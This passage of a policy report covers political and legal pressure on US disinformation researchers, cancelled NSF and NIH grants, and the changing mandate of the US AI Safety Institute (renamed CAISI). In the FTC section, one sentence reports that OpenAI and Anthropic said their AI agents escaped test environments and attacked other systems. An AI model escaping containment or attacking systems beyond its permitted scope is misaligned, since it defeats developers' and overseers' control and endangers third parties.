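The researchers answered that they were private citizens who could report posts like anyone else, and that they had no power over the platforms. *The Long Fuse* credits the idea for the partnership to Stanford students who had interned at CISA. Stamos told the House Judiciary Committee that he wanted to correct misperceptions about both projects.

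The email and the tips show that the partnership worked closely with officials, but they do not show that anyone threatened a platform. Even if the project began at CISA's request, that would not make CISA responsible for every ticket. Still, reporting posts went beyond research, because the analysts were trying to influence what platforms did with other people's speech during an election. A voter whose post was removed had reason to ask who had reported it.

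### Subpoenas, lawsuits and the end of the observatory

In late 2022 Mike Benz, a former State Department official, began writing on his blog that the partnership had got 22 million tweets censored. The number came from a count the partnership made after the election of tweets that had spread the most viral rumours. No one had complained to Twitter about most of those tweets.

Elon Musk, who had just bought Twitter, gave several journalists access to its internal messages, and they began publishing the "Twitter Files" that December. Two of them, Matt Taibbi and Michael Shellenberger, took up Benz's theory. In *The Tragic Victimhood of "Disinformation Experts"*, published in Racket News, Taibbi mocks former counterterrorism officials who had won praise as disinformation experts. The complaint had some merit, because a researcher who decides which political claims are false needs both parties'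 trust.

Republicans took control of the House of Representatives in January 2023. Jim Jordan, who chaired the Judiciary Committee and its new subcommittee on the "weaponization" of government, demanded documents and interviews from the researchers and subpoenaed Stanford. Congress had a legitimate subject to investigate, since CISA is a federal agency and the public could not otherwise see its dealings with the partnership. The committee published the July 2020 email in a 103-page report that November. It also released the tickets, which DiResta says contain no government demands.

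In May 2023 America First Legal, a group founded by Donald Trump's adviser Stephen Miller, sued Stamos, DiResta, their universities' researchers and the other partners. Its clients were Jim Hoft, who runs the right-wing site The Gateway Pundit, and Jill Hines, a Louisiana activist who opposed vaccine mandates. They sought damages for a class they said numbered in the millions.

The researchers also received threats and online abuse. NPR reported in June 2024 that the lawsuits and document requests had cost the institutions millions of dollars in legal fees. By then the partnership had announced on its website that it would not work on the 2024 election or any later one.

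Stamos stepped down as head of the observatory in November 2023, and Stanford did not renew DiResta's contract in June 2024. Platformer's *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled* reported that the university had told others on the eight-person team to look for work elsewhere. Stanford denied that it was dismantling the observatory because of outside pressure and said the founding grants were running out. DiResta says the lawsuits, subpoenas and political pressure were the reason. Both explanations could be true, because new donors are less likely to fund a centre under subpoena, and Stanford had to spend millions defending it.

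Stanford kept the work on child safety. The University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public carried on, and GeekWire noted that the university had just given Kate Starbird, one of the centre's leaders, a prestigious lecture award. Starbird faced the same lawsuit and congressional inquiry as her Stanford colleagues, so outside pressure alone did not determine whether a centre survived.

### What the courts decided

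Louisiana, Missouri and five social media users, including Hines and Hoft, had meanwhile sued the Biden administration, arguing that the White House and several agencies had pressured platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. On 4 July 2023 Terry Doughty, a federal judge in Louisiana, barred much of the government from contacting platforms about lawful posts. He wrote that, if the allegations were true, the case might involve the most massive attack on free speech in US history. DiResta says Doughty invented a quotation that had her admitting the partnership was designed to get around the First Amendment.

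The Supreme Court reversed the injunction by six votes to three on 26 June 2024. According to SCOTUSblog's *Murthy v. Missouri*, the majority held that the plaintiffs lacked standing to ask for one. Standing requires a plaintiff to show an injury that the defendant probably caused and that a court order could fix. According to the Federalist Society's summary, most plaintiffs could not link the restrictions on their posts to government pressure rather than the platforms' own policies, and none could show a substantial risk that officials would cause such an injury again. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that platforms "had independent incentives to moderate content and often exercised their own judgment", as quoted in NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *A Biden Administration Supreme Court Victory*.

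The Court did not decide whether officials had violated the First Amendment, or when persuading a platform becomes coercing it. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by two colleagues, would have ruled on the First Amendment question and thought at least one plaintiff deserved an injunction, according to National Review. The researchers were not defendants, so the ruling did not clear them either.

The Trump administration inherited the case and settled it in March 2026. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)* explains that the agreement bars the Surgeon General, the CDC and CISA from coercing platforms into removing content. According to Particle News, the agreement lasts ten years and protects only the individual plaintiffs' accounts and the two states' official accounts. Officials may still tell a platform that a post is wrong, as long as they don't threaten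 it. The settlement is weak evidence about what the Biden administration did, because the officials who signed it already agreed with the plaintiffs.

Doughty dismissed the suit against the researchers on 1 July 2026, after letting America First Legal collect documents and testimony. DiResta recounts that only one ticket in either project contained Hines's material, and an analyst had marked it out of scope. Nineteen tickets contained material from The Gateway Pundit, and the partnership forwarded some of them. In one case, Facebook had labelled the post hours before the partnership reported it. Doughty agreed with the defendants that the evidence gave no factual basis for concluding that they had coerced any platform to censor Hines or Hoft.

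DiResta tells the story as a defendant, but the ruling carries weight because the judge had been receptive to the censorship theory in 2023. The ruling covers only two plaintiffs' posts, and it came two years after the observatory had lost most of its staff.

### Federal measures since January 2025

Trump signed an order on "ending federal censorship" on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The order accused the previous administration of using the fight against "misinformation" to suppress speech it disliked. It forbade federal officials to spend public money on unconstitutional censorship and told the attorney general to investigate what agencies had done over the previous four years. The order treated the disputed charge of censorship as established before the investigation had begun, although its ban, on its face, only restated the Constitution. The National Science Foundation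 cancelled many grants for misinformation research that spring. A separate order in July addressed "woke AI".

The State Department's Global Engagement Center tracked propaganda from Russia, China and other countries. Republicans objected that it had funded groups that also rated American news outlets, including $100,000 for the Global Disinformation Index, a British nonprofit that rates news sites for advertisers. Congress let the centre's legal authority expire in December 2024, while Joe Biden was still president. The department moved some of the staff to a smaller office, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed that office in April 2025. Rubio said the government had spent more than $50 million a year on an operation that silenced Americans. The closure also ended work on foreign propaganda, which even many critics of the centre considered a proper task for the department.

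In May 2025 Rubio announced that the United States would refuse visas to foreigners who censored Americans. That December the State Department sent consular officers a cable with instructions to check whether applicants for H-1B visas, which go to skilled workers, had worked in fields such as content moderation, fact-checking or online safety, and to refuse those they found complicit in censoring protected speech in the United States. Such work did not automatically disqualify an applicant, but even a moderator who had removed child abuse images now had to worry that an officer might treat that work as censorship.

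On 23 December 2025 the department barred five Europeans:

- Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner
- Imran Ahmed, head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate
- Clare Melford, head of the Global Disinformation Index
- Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon, who lead HateAid, a German group that helps victims of online abuse

The case for the ban was strongest for Breton. In August 2024, shortly before Musk interviewed Trump on X, Breton publicly warned Musk about his duties under European law. A country may reasonably object when a foreign official warns a platform about a conversation with one of its presidential candidates. The other four held no public office. HateAid's reports get priority treatment under European law, but the platforms still decide what to remove. Ahmed, a legal permanent resident of the United States, sued, and within days a federal judge temporarily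 blocked the government from detaining him.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, used its power to demand documents from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news outlets. According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, it sent the demand on 20 May 2025. NewsGuard petitioned against the demand in January 2026, calling it retaliation for protected speech. The Global Disinformation Index received a similar demand, signed by the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, and sued. The tracker reports that, according to the lawsuit, the group's funding has shrunk since November 2024. The FTC had a possible legal ground, because companies that agree to boycott a publisher may be breaking competition law. The Global Disinformation Index says that it neither buys nor sells advertising and that its customers make their own decisions.

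### Inquiries that touch AI safety groups

Congressional inquiries into AI groups have so far mostly concerned data centres and foreign money. In July 2026, six House Republicans asked the Justice Department to investigate foreign-linked groups that try to influence AI policy. In their letter (Office of Rep. Gooden, 2026), they cite reports of Chinese and Russian state media attacking American data centres, and of a network of socialist nonprofits tied to Neville Roy Singham, a businessman based in China. They also ask whether groups that campaign on AI infrastructure or export controls should register as foreign agents. Covert foreign funding is a proper subject for investigation, and the letter names no AI safety research group.

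The House tax committee has opened a similar inquiry. Its chairman, Jason Smith, says that Chinese money has reached nonprofits organizing protests against data centres, according to NOTUS's *Republicans Are Investigating Anti-Data-Center Nonprofits Over Their China Ties*. A Treasury spokesperson responded that tax-exempt status "is not a shield for foreign influence". This inquiry is also about opposition to building data centres, and there is no public record of a congressional subpoena or tax inquiry aimed at an AI safety research group.

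In a November 2024 letter to the attorney general, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, asked about foreign influence on American AI policy and whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research nonprofit, should have registered as a foreign agent.

Crozier (2026), in the press article *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, questions the independence of groups that warn about AI, charging that Anthropic's allies fund them. At least one financial tie is real, since Coefficient Giving's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. Such ties are a good reason to check a group's findings, but they do not show that the findings are wrong.

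The FTC took the clearest official action toward an AI safety nonprofit. On 30 September 2026, an official confirmed an investigation that covers leading AI companies and METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests how well AI models can carry out long tasks on their own (Capelouto and Gold, 2026, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*). The commission says it is examining whether the companies broke consumer protection law (Constantin, 2026, *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify*). Regulators had good reason to ask questions, because both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents escaped test environments and attacked other systems.

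METR's role in the investigation is less clear. It has tested both companies' models and may be involved only as a witness with useful evidence, since the commission can demand documents from witnesses too. METR is an unlikely target for penalties because the law largely exempts genuine nonprofits from the commission's consumer protection enforcement. But even a witness has to pay lawyers, and a company may share less with an outside tester whose files the government can demand.

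*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that by 26 October the FTC had sent OpenAI and Anthropic document demands of about 50 pages each and ordered Anthropic executives to testify. The FTC had not confirmed any demand to METR, but said more organisations would receive demands.

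## US research grants since January 2025

The misinformation grants that the National Science Foundation (NSF) cancelled in spring 2025 were part of a much wider round of cancellations. Within months of Donald Trump's return to office, the NSF and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had ended more than two thousand research grants that expert reviewers had approved.

### How reviewers normally choose a grant

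Before 2025, most NSF and NIH grants were arm's-length funding. A scientist writes a long application that sets out the problem, the method and the budget. At the NIH, a "study section" of outside scientists scores it, an advisory council reviews it again, and the head of the relevant institute decides whether to fund it. At the NSF, a programme officer, usually a scientist, collects outside reviews and recommends which proposals to fund. The NSF funds about 10,000 of the 50,000 proposals it receives each year.

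Presidents and Congress set budgets and broad priorities, but political appointees seldom picked individual projects. In Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), 17 researchers suing the NIH argue that Congress designed the agency's procedures to keep partisan preconceptions out of science. Grants usually run for several years, and laboratories rely on that funding to hire people. Agencies rarely ended a grant early unless the researchers had broken the rules or failed to do the work.

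### Word lists and form letters

In his first two days in office, Trump signed orders telling agencies to end "equity-related" grants and programmes linked to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Agencies identified these grants largely by searching for keywords.

In October 2024, Senator Ted Cruz's staff on the Senate Commerce Committee published a report on NSF grants with an appendix of 696 keywords, grouped under gender, race, environmental justice, social justice and status. On 11 February 2025, Cruz released a database of what he called "woke" DEI grants, worth about $2 billion. *Science under Threat* (Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer, 2026) cites news reports that NSF staff were by then screening active grants with a list that closely followed Cruz's appendix. Journalists compiled a public list of 197 such terms from several agencies, including "women", "climate crisis", "barrier"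 and "bias".

A word search is a crude way to find an ideology, since "equity" can mean company shares and "bias" can mean a statistical error. A flagged word did not automatically end a grant. Science News' *See the alarming extent of NIH and NSF funding cuts in 2025* describes a cancelled grant that mentioned the "diversity" of certain cells, but nobody outside the agency knows whether that word was the reason.

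The agencies also changed their stated priorities. The NSF's cuts targeted DEI, environmental justice and misinformation (*A crowdsourced database tracks US science grant cancellations*, Physics Today, 2025). NIH guidance ruled out research on "DEI objectives, gender identity, or COVID–19" (quoted in *US Supreme Court upholds termination of DEI grants from NIH*, JURIST, 2025). Agencies then relied on a federal regulation that lets them end a grant that no longer serves their priorities, if the grant's terms allow it. Many researchers received a form letter that did not explain what was wrong with their project.

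The NSF's list shows 1,752 terminated grants worth $1.4 billion, according to Granted's *NSF Data Reveals STEM Education Bore the Brunt of 1,752 Grant Cuts* (2026). Science and mathematics education lost 839 of those grants and nearly two thirds of the money, probably because many education grants aim to bring under-represented students into science. Rohner and colleagues cite a count of 1,996, which includes suspended grants.

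Grant Witness, a volunteer project that tracks the cancellations, gives lower sums. Its *NSF Report for Week of Mar 23, 2026* (2026) puts lost NSF funding at $693 million, and its *NIH Report for Week of Mar 16, 2026* (2026) puts lost NIH funding at $518 million. The NSF's $1.4 billion probably includes money that researchers had spent before the letters arrived.

Terminations had nearly stopped by early 2026, but the NSF then began disrupting grants in other ways. *New Grant Disruptions at NSF* (Ross, 2026) reports that in April the agency suspended 18 grants at the University of California, Berkeley, saying that the researchers had not disclosed enough about foreign funding. In May Grant Witness detected the NSF's first outright termination since 2025.

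### The argument that politics came first

The government's best defence is that choosing among thousands of good proposals always involves values. The Department of Justice's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* points out that President Biden also told agencies to favour grants that advanced racial equity, and to review funding restrictions that Trump had imposed in his first term. It cites two Supreme Court decisions. In 1991 the Court let the government fund family planning programmes while refusing to fund those that encouraged abortion. In 1998 it let an arts agency consider "general standards of decency" when awarding grants. On this view, voters elected a president who opposes DEI, and he need not keep funding it.

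In *Whiplash*, Krylov, Tanzman and colleagues (2026) criticize both administrations. In their account, the government paid for science after the Second World War and left scientists to judge its quality. Funding agencies were the first to break this arrangement, they argue, by adding ideological criteria beyond scientific merit. They consider removing those criteria legitimate and necessary, but think rapid, indiscriminate cuts risk politicizing research again from the other side.

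There is good evidence that such criteria existed. From late 2022, the Energy Department's Office of Science required applicants to submit a plan for promoting equity and inclusion, which reviewers considered alongside the science. Congress had also told the NSF in 2010 to count wider participation by women and minorities among a project's possible benefits. Some of the applicants whose grants Cruz's staff flagged had therefore used the words in response to these criteria.

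This history justifies changing the application form. It is a much weaker reason to cancel a study, such as one on why asthma kills more Black children, because race is the subject of that study, not a test the applicant had to pass. Krylov and colleagues want agencies to return to merit-based review and stay neutral between topics, a standard the word lists met no better than the equity plans had.

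### Two orders on science and grants

On 23 May 2025 Trump signed *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (2025), as printed in the Federal Register. It requires federal agencies to use science that is:

- reproducible
- transparent
- open about error and uncertainty
- collaborative and interdisciplinary
- sceptical of its own findings and assumptions
- built on hypotheses that evidence could disprove
- subject to unbiased peer review
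- willing to accept negative results
- free of conflicts of interest

Few scientists would object to this list. Trump also gave specific reasons for the order. The CDC had let a teachers' union edit its guidance on reopening schools during the pandemic. The fisheries service had relied on a worst-case projection for a whale population that it thought was "very likely" wrong, and a federal appeals court had rejected the result. CEI, a think tank that favours deregulation, welcomed the order as a "sea-change" in *Restoring Gold Standard Science executive order directly confronts the reproducibility crisis*. In *Executive Order 'Restoring Gold Standard Science'* (2025), FABBS, a federation of behavioural science societies, disputed the order's premise that public trust in scientists was collapsing, since trust had begun to recover.

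The more important dispute is over who applies the standard. Each agency head must put a senior political appointee in charge of judging alleged violations. The appointee can correct the agency's scientific information and refer employees for discipline, and "may consult" officials with scientific expertise but doesn't have to. The order also replaced the scientific integrity policies that agencies had adopted under Biden with those in force the day before he took office. An appointee who disliked a climate projection could therefore find that it rested on "highly unlikely" assumptions without the agreement of any scientist outside the chain of command.

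The second order, *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking* (2025, also in the Federal Register), was signed on 7 August and covers grants directly. It requires a senior appointee to approve each call for proposals. Before an agency awards a grant, its reviewers or programme staff must discuss the applications with the appointee or a deputy. Appointees may not "routinely defer" to anyone's recommendations, and peer review is only advisory. Grants must, where applicable, "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities". Appointees also review active grants every year, and new grants must let the agency end them "for convenience", without showing that the researcher did anything wrong.

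Trump's reasons included complaints that many researchers share. These were that other laboratories cannot reproduce a significant share of published results, that universities spend much of their grant money on administration, and that institutions with expert grant writers have an advantage. Researchers can test all of these complaints against evidence, and the order does call on agencies to prefer universities with lower overheads and to spread grants more widely. But a political appointee's independent judgment does not make an experiment easier to reproduce. *White House Issues Executive Order on Oversight of Federal Grants* (Seger, 2025), written for a federation of biology societies, called the order an attempt to subvert peer review. An agency could still follow its reviewers in nearly every case, but an appointee can now overrule them on any grant.

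### What the courts decided and which money came back

Researchers, universities and states sued, and courts mostly ruled that the cancellations were unlawful. The plaintiffs had more trouble establishing which court could order the money restored.

In the main NIH case, William Young, a federal judge in Boston, ruled on 16 June 2025 that the terminations were "void and illegal" (Waldman 2025, *Federal Judge Deems Trump Administration’s Termination of NIH Grants Illegal*). Young accepted that a new administration may change course, even unwisely, but held that it must act reasonably and explain itself. On 21 August the Supreme Court ruled that he probably lacked the power to review the individual terminations, because disputes over money owed under a grant belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which handles claims for payment from the government. But the justices left in place Young's ruling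 that the NIH's directives were unlawful.

The NIH nevertheless restored funding to many of the terminated grants over the following months, according to GBH's *NIH agrees to resume consideration of grant applications stalled by Trump orders* (2025). At the end of December it also settled the part of the case that concerned stalled applications, agreeing to review them without using its anti-DEI directive. On the day of the settlement it approved 634 of 674 pending renewals, or 94 percent, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*. This rate suggests that little had been wrong with the applications scientifically. Higher Ed Dive reported that the settlement did not cover nearly 850 terminated grants. An appeals court heard the government's challenge to Young's ruling on 6 January 2026. In September the 17 researchers brought their own class action against the NIH.

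Researchers at the University of California won the broadest protection. In June 2025 Judge Rita Lin ordered the NSF and two other agencies to restore their grants, and in September she extended the order to the NIH and the departments of defence and transportation. An appeals court upheld the main part of the order on 26 May 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anti-DEI UC Research Grant Cuts Are Likely Unconstitutional* (2026), it held that the DEI cancellations probably violated the First Amendment because the government was trying to suppress views it disliked. The court reversed the part of the order that protected researchers only because they had received form letters.

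To avoid handing over internal documents, the NSF, the NIH and three other agencies admitted in July 2026 that they had chosen grants that "expressed, or were presumed to express, viewpoints disfavored by the Administration". The Energy Department admitted that in October 2025 it had ended 283 grants in states that voted for Kamala Harris and spared 340 in states that voted for Trump, solely because of how the states had voted. Both admissions appear in Farella's *Thakur v. Trump* (2025), a timeline by a law firm that represents the researchers. The first admission fits the government's legal theory that it may consider viewpoints when it awards or ends grants, but the Energy Department's decisions had nothing to do with the content of the research.

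On 16 November 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the government's appeal, and no justice publicly dissented, according to ABC News' *Supreme Court rebuffs Trump administration appeal over DEI funding cuts* (2026). The refusal sets no national precedent, and the lawsuit continues. Daily Bruin's *Supreme Court will not hear Trump administration’s appeal regarding UC grant suspension* (2026) puts the money at stake at $150 million, while LAist's *US Supreme Court rejects Trump’s effort to impose DEI policies* (2026) puts it at roughly $1 billion, presumably because it counts grants from more agencies. Lin's orders protect only University of California researchers, so a scientist elsewhere who received the same letter needs a different lawsuit to challenge it.

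Harvard also won in a lower court over a freeze on more than $2 billion in grants. In October 2026 appeals judges appeared sceptical of the government's argument that the case belonged in the claims court, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Doubts Harvard Grant Fight Belongs In Claims Court*. Law360's *Judge Says OMB Can't Change Grant Terms After Award* reports that in July another Massachusetts judge ruled that the administration cannot use a change of policy to rewrite the terms of grants already awarded and then cancel them. That ruling limits what the August 2025 order can do to old grants, but it gives less help to researchers who accept new grants that include the termination clause.

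### A budget that Congress kept and agencies spent slowly

For 2026 the White House proposed cutting the NSF's budget from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion. In January 2026 Congress instead gave the agency about $8.75 billion. Congress also slightly raised the NIH's budget, which the White House had wanted to cut by about 40 percent.

The NSF still made only about 8,650 awards in the 2025 budget year, the fewest since 1985, compared with an average of about 11,380 in the previous four years, according to the university association AAU. Partway through the 2026 budget year it had made 2,179, compared with an average of 5,865 by that point. Paying for several years of a grant at once would also reduce the number of awards, but the AAU found that total funding was running behind as well.

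In November 2026, researchers sued over an NSF plan to phase out the office that funds 64 percent of US social science research, according to Law360's *National Science Foundation Sued Over Plan To Defund Unit*. Closing the office would end support for whole fields, including projects that contained no flagged words.

### Self-censorship among economists

The chilling effect in gun research took years to appear in the number of published papers. Rohner and colleagues could look for one in economics within months, because economists post their papers online before journals review them. Economics also receives little federal money, so cancelled grants alone are unlikely to change what economists write about.

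The researchers collected 28,081 papers posted between January 2020 and June 2026. They split American universities into two groups at the median share of research spending that came from the federal government. About half of the 15,022 American papers came from teams mainly at universities above the median. The researchers used 2,943 British papers as a second comparison group, because British economists had little to fear from the US government.

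They then searched each abstract for the 197 flagged terms and used a language model to check whether each term referred to gender, race or the environment, so that "equity" meaning shares would not count. Finally, they compared how much the share of papers with such terms changed in each group after January 2025. If economists everywhere had lost interest in these subjects at the same rate, the difference between the groups would be zero.

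| Comparison | Difference in the change, in percentage points | Probability of a gap this large by chance |
|---|---|---|
| More against less dependent US universities | −2.7 | 2.5% |
| More dependent US universities against Britain | −3.0 | 6.8% |
| Same authors, grouped by their team's universities | −2.7 | 4.7% |
| Same authors, grouped by their own university | −1.2 | 22% |

Only about 11 percent of papers used a flagged term in one of these senses, so a drop of 2.7 percentage points is roughly a quarter of the usual share. Papers from the less dependent American universities showed no change compared with British ones, so a general American trend is an unlikely explanation. Adding the words from Cruz's appendix produced a similar drop of 2.4 points.

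The drop persisted among papers that did not acknowledge federal money. The government had no control over those papers, so Rohner and colleagues think self-censorship is the most likely explanation, though pressure from university administrators could have the same effect. Papers mainly about gender, race or the environment accounted for about half of the drop, but that half is not statistically significant on its own. Economists at the more dependent universities seem to have kept studying the environment but stopped using the flagged words.

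The evidence is suggestive but not strong. The result depends on how the researchers assign authors to groups, and it disappears when they count every flagged word regardless of its meaning. The method also measures only differences between groups, so the comparison within the United States would have missed a change if all American economists had become equally cautious. Fields that depend much more on federal grants, such as public health, may have reacted more strongly, but this study cannot show whether they did.

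### Grants on AI safety and fairness

The published tallies group lost grants by agency, state or broad field, so they do not show how many concerned AI safety. AI safety was not among the subjects that the NSF and NIH gave as reasons for cancelling grants.

The NSF's main programme on the subject, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, had also stopped taking proposals before Trump returned, with its second and last round due in January 2024. The NSF set it up in 2023 with Coefficient Giving and planned to award about $20 million. One of the first grants went to the University of Wisconsin–Madison for work on keeping AI systems safe in situations unlike their training data. A separate programme on fairness in AI, partly funded by Amazon, made its last awards in 2022. Neither programme therefore had an open call for the new administration to cancel, although some of their grants were still running.

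Fairness research was more exposed than research on dangerous capabilities. A proposal to test whether a hiring model is biased against women would match several of the 197 listed terms, while one to test whether a model can help someone build a weapon would probably match none. Research on "trustworthy AI" often covers both, so its exposure would depend on how the applicant described it.

In the August 2025 order, Trump complained that the NSF had spent millions on "AI-powered social media censorship tools". He apparently meant projects such as Course Correct, also at Wisconsin, which was designed to help journalists find and correct false claims online. House Republicans had attacked it in a February 2024 report. Course Correct used AI to study misinformation and did not study the dangers of AI. But the power the order created extends beyond censorship tools and DEI. An appointee who decided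 that AI safety research slowed American companies down could refuse a new grant for it, however highly reviewers had scored the proposal.

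## The US AI Safety Institute under two administrations

The US institute tests AI models with its own staff, so the new rules on research grants hardly affect it. But President Biden created it by executive action, and no statute requires a later president to keep it or specifies what it must study. Under President Trump, it has been renamed twice and lost two directors within three months, and officials have reportedly told it to stop publishing evaluations. It has also gained access to models from three more companies.

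### Founding by executive order

In October 2023 Biden signed an order on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development of AI. The following month, the Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute within one of its agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the government announced it at a British summit on AI safety. NIST's AI guidelines are voluntary, and the institute has never had the power to block a model's release.

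Elizabeth Kelly became the institute's first director in early 2024. She reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let the institute test their models before release, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025). Also in 2024, NIST launched a consortium of about 200 outside partners to help develop guidelines, according to The National. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Apple and Meta joined, but Elon Musk's companies xAI and Tesla did not.

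Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* reported that Republicans and Democrats both considered the institute important. They disagreed about the executive order behind it, which covered much more than testing, including discrimination by AI systems. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order because it "imposes radical left-wing ideas on the development of this technology".

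### The feared layoffs of February 2025

Trump repealed Biden's order as soon as he returned to office. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) described Biden's AI policies as "overreaching and harmful". The institute stayed open after the repeal, but Kelly left on 5 February 2025, and the government did not include the institute in its delegation to an AI summit in Paris that month.

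On 19 February, Axios and Bloomberg reported that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. The cuts were part of a wider effort by Musk's cost-cutting team and targeted people still on probation, which typically lasts a year in federal jobs. Meyer (2025) explained in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* that most of the institute's staff were on probation because the institute was so new. The cuts could therefore have removed most of its staff, even though the rule for choosing whom to dismiss did not mention AI safety.

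The government gave efficiency as its general reason for cutting probationary staff, but probationary status shows only how recently someone was hired. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, said the savings would be trivial and the harm to national security immense. The institute narrowly escaped major cuts, and no official explained why. Howard Lutnick, who took over the Commerce Department that same week, had praised NIST's AI scientists at his confirmation hearing and called the agency "an essential hub of knowledge".

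### The partner agreement of March 2025

In March NIST sent the consortium's members a revised research agreement. According to Wired, which obtained it, the earlier version had listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" among the skills NIST wanted from its partners. The new version dropped all three and asked members to prioritize "reducing ideological bias". It also dropped a request for tools to label synthetic content and trace where content came from.

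Ideological bias in language models is a legitimate subject for research. A model used by millions of people is at fault if it gives one party's answers to disputed questions. But the earlier agreement had also asked for help in finding models that discriminate by race, sex, age or wealth, and researchers can measure these biases as well as ideological bias. NIST kept ideological bias on its list and removed the others without pointing to evidence that they mattered less.

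The agreement set priorities for outside partners but did not specify what the institute's own testers should conclude. Its effect on the partners' work is hard to establish because a company or university could keep studying fairness with its own money.

### A new name and a narrower mandate

In May 2025, Axios reported that the administration planned to rename the institute the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, and that a draft press release gave it largely the same duties as before. The name Lutnick announced on 3 June, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), omitted the word "safety".

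The center was to focus on national security risks and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American companies abroad, according to techyes' *Trump ai safety institute name mission change*, a repost of an article from The Verge. Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that the institute's standards would no longer limit innovators.

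The charge does not fit the institute well, because it had no authority over what a model could output and companies were free to ignore its standards. A better argument for the change is that a body with few staff has to choose which risks to work on, and AI help with weapons or hacking could kill people or shut down hospitals. An elected government may reasonably put those risks ahead of fairness. The narrower mandate may also have protected the institute from the kind of attack that ended the Stanford Internet Observatory's election work, because Republicans did not object to research on biological weapons.

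The institute's new duty to oppose foreign regulation was harder to combine with testing, because an evaluation that found a serious danger in an American model would give other governments a reason to regulate it.

### More testing, and a consortium without "safety"

The renamed center continued to test AI, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* observed, although many people had expected it to promote AI instead. In September 2025, it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It then issued guidance on the statistics of model evaluations and on monitoring models after release, and agreed to help the government's purchasing agency evaluate the AI systems it buys.

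On 5 May 2026 the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The total does not separate tests under Biden from those under Trump. Developers often supplied models with weakened safeguards or none, which lets testers measure what a model can do instead of how often it refuses. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where specialists from other agencies can take part.

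By then, the Commerce Department had renegotiated OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2024 agreements to fit Lutnick's instructions and the president's AI plan, but it did not publish the new terms. Still, five leading developers now had testing agreements, up from two under Biden. One of the new signatories was xAI, whose owner had kept it out of the consortium in 2024.

Later in May, NIST renamed the AI Safety Consortium the Artificial Intelligence Consortium. It said the new name reflected "newly expanded goals", including innovation and AI adoption, and that the change would help carry out Trump's AI plan. The consortium would have six groups working on measurement and evaluation and would "continue some of its previous work", but NIST did not say which work would stop. It also invited new members.

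### Two directors in three months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct the center. He was out of the job after four days.

Accounts of the episode differ. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said Burns was still completing the hiring process when the department chose someone else. A department official thanked him and said only that the department had decided to go in a different direction. The Associated Press later reported that the department had hired and then fired him. According to the Washington Post, as relayed in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic. The company was then in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of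 its models.

Burns would have overseen tests of his former employer's products, which was a fair objection to appointing him. But a government can usually deal with such a conflict by making the official sell any shares and stay out of decisions about the company. Burns had also worked at OpenAI, whose models the center tests too, yet the Post's account mentions only Anthropic. If that account is right, the White House objected to his ties to one company it was fighting, not to industry ties in general.

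The department gave the job to Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term and had more experience managing research than most candidates. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that in June, Fall held technical meetings in Washington while Lutnick handled a confrontation with Anthropic over export controls.

Fall resigned on 20 July, after about three months. He gave no public explanation, and a Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary (*Trump AI security agency head resigns*, 2026). In April the department had called Fall the "next Director", and its statement to Mitchell did not mention a short term. Arvind Raman, a former Purdue University engineering dean who had become NIST's director three weeks earlier, took over as acting head. The department expected to name a permanent director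 within weeks, but had not done so by early November.

### The June 2026 order and the halt on publication

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity. The order (The White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*) tells the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out any compulsory licence.

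The order does not name CAISI. The three lead agencies only have to consult the commerce secretary, through NIST's director, and they share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order also covers only cyber capabilities, so it creates no new process for testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon.

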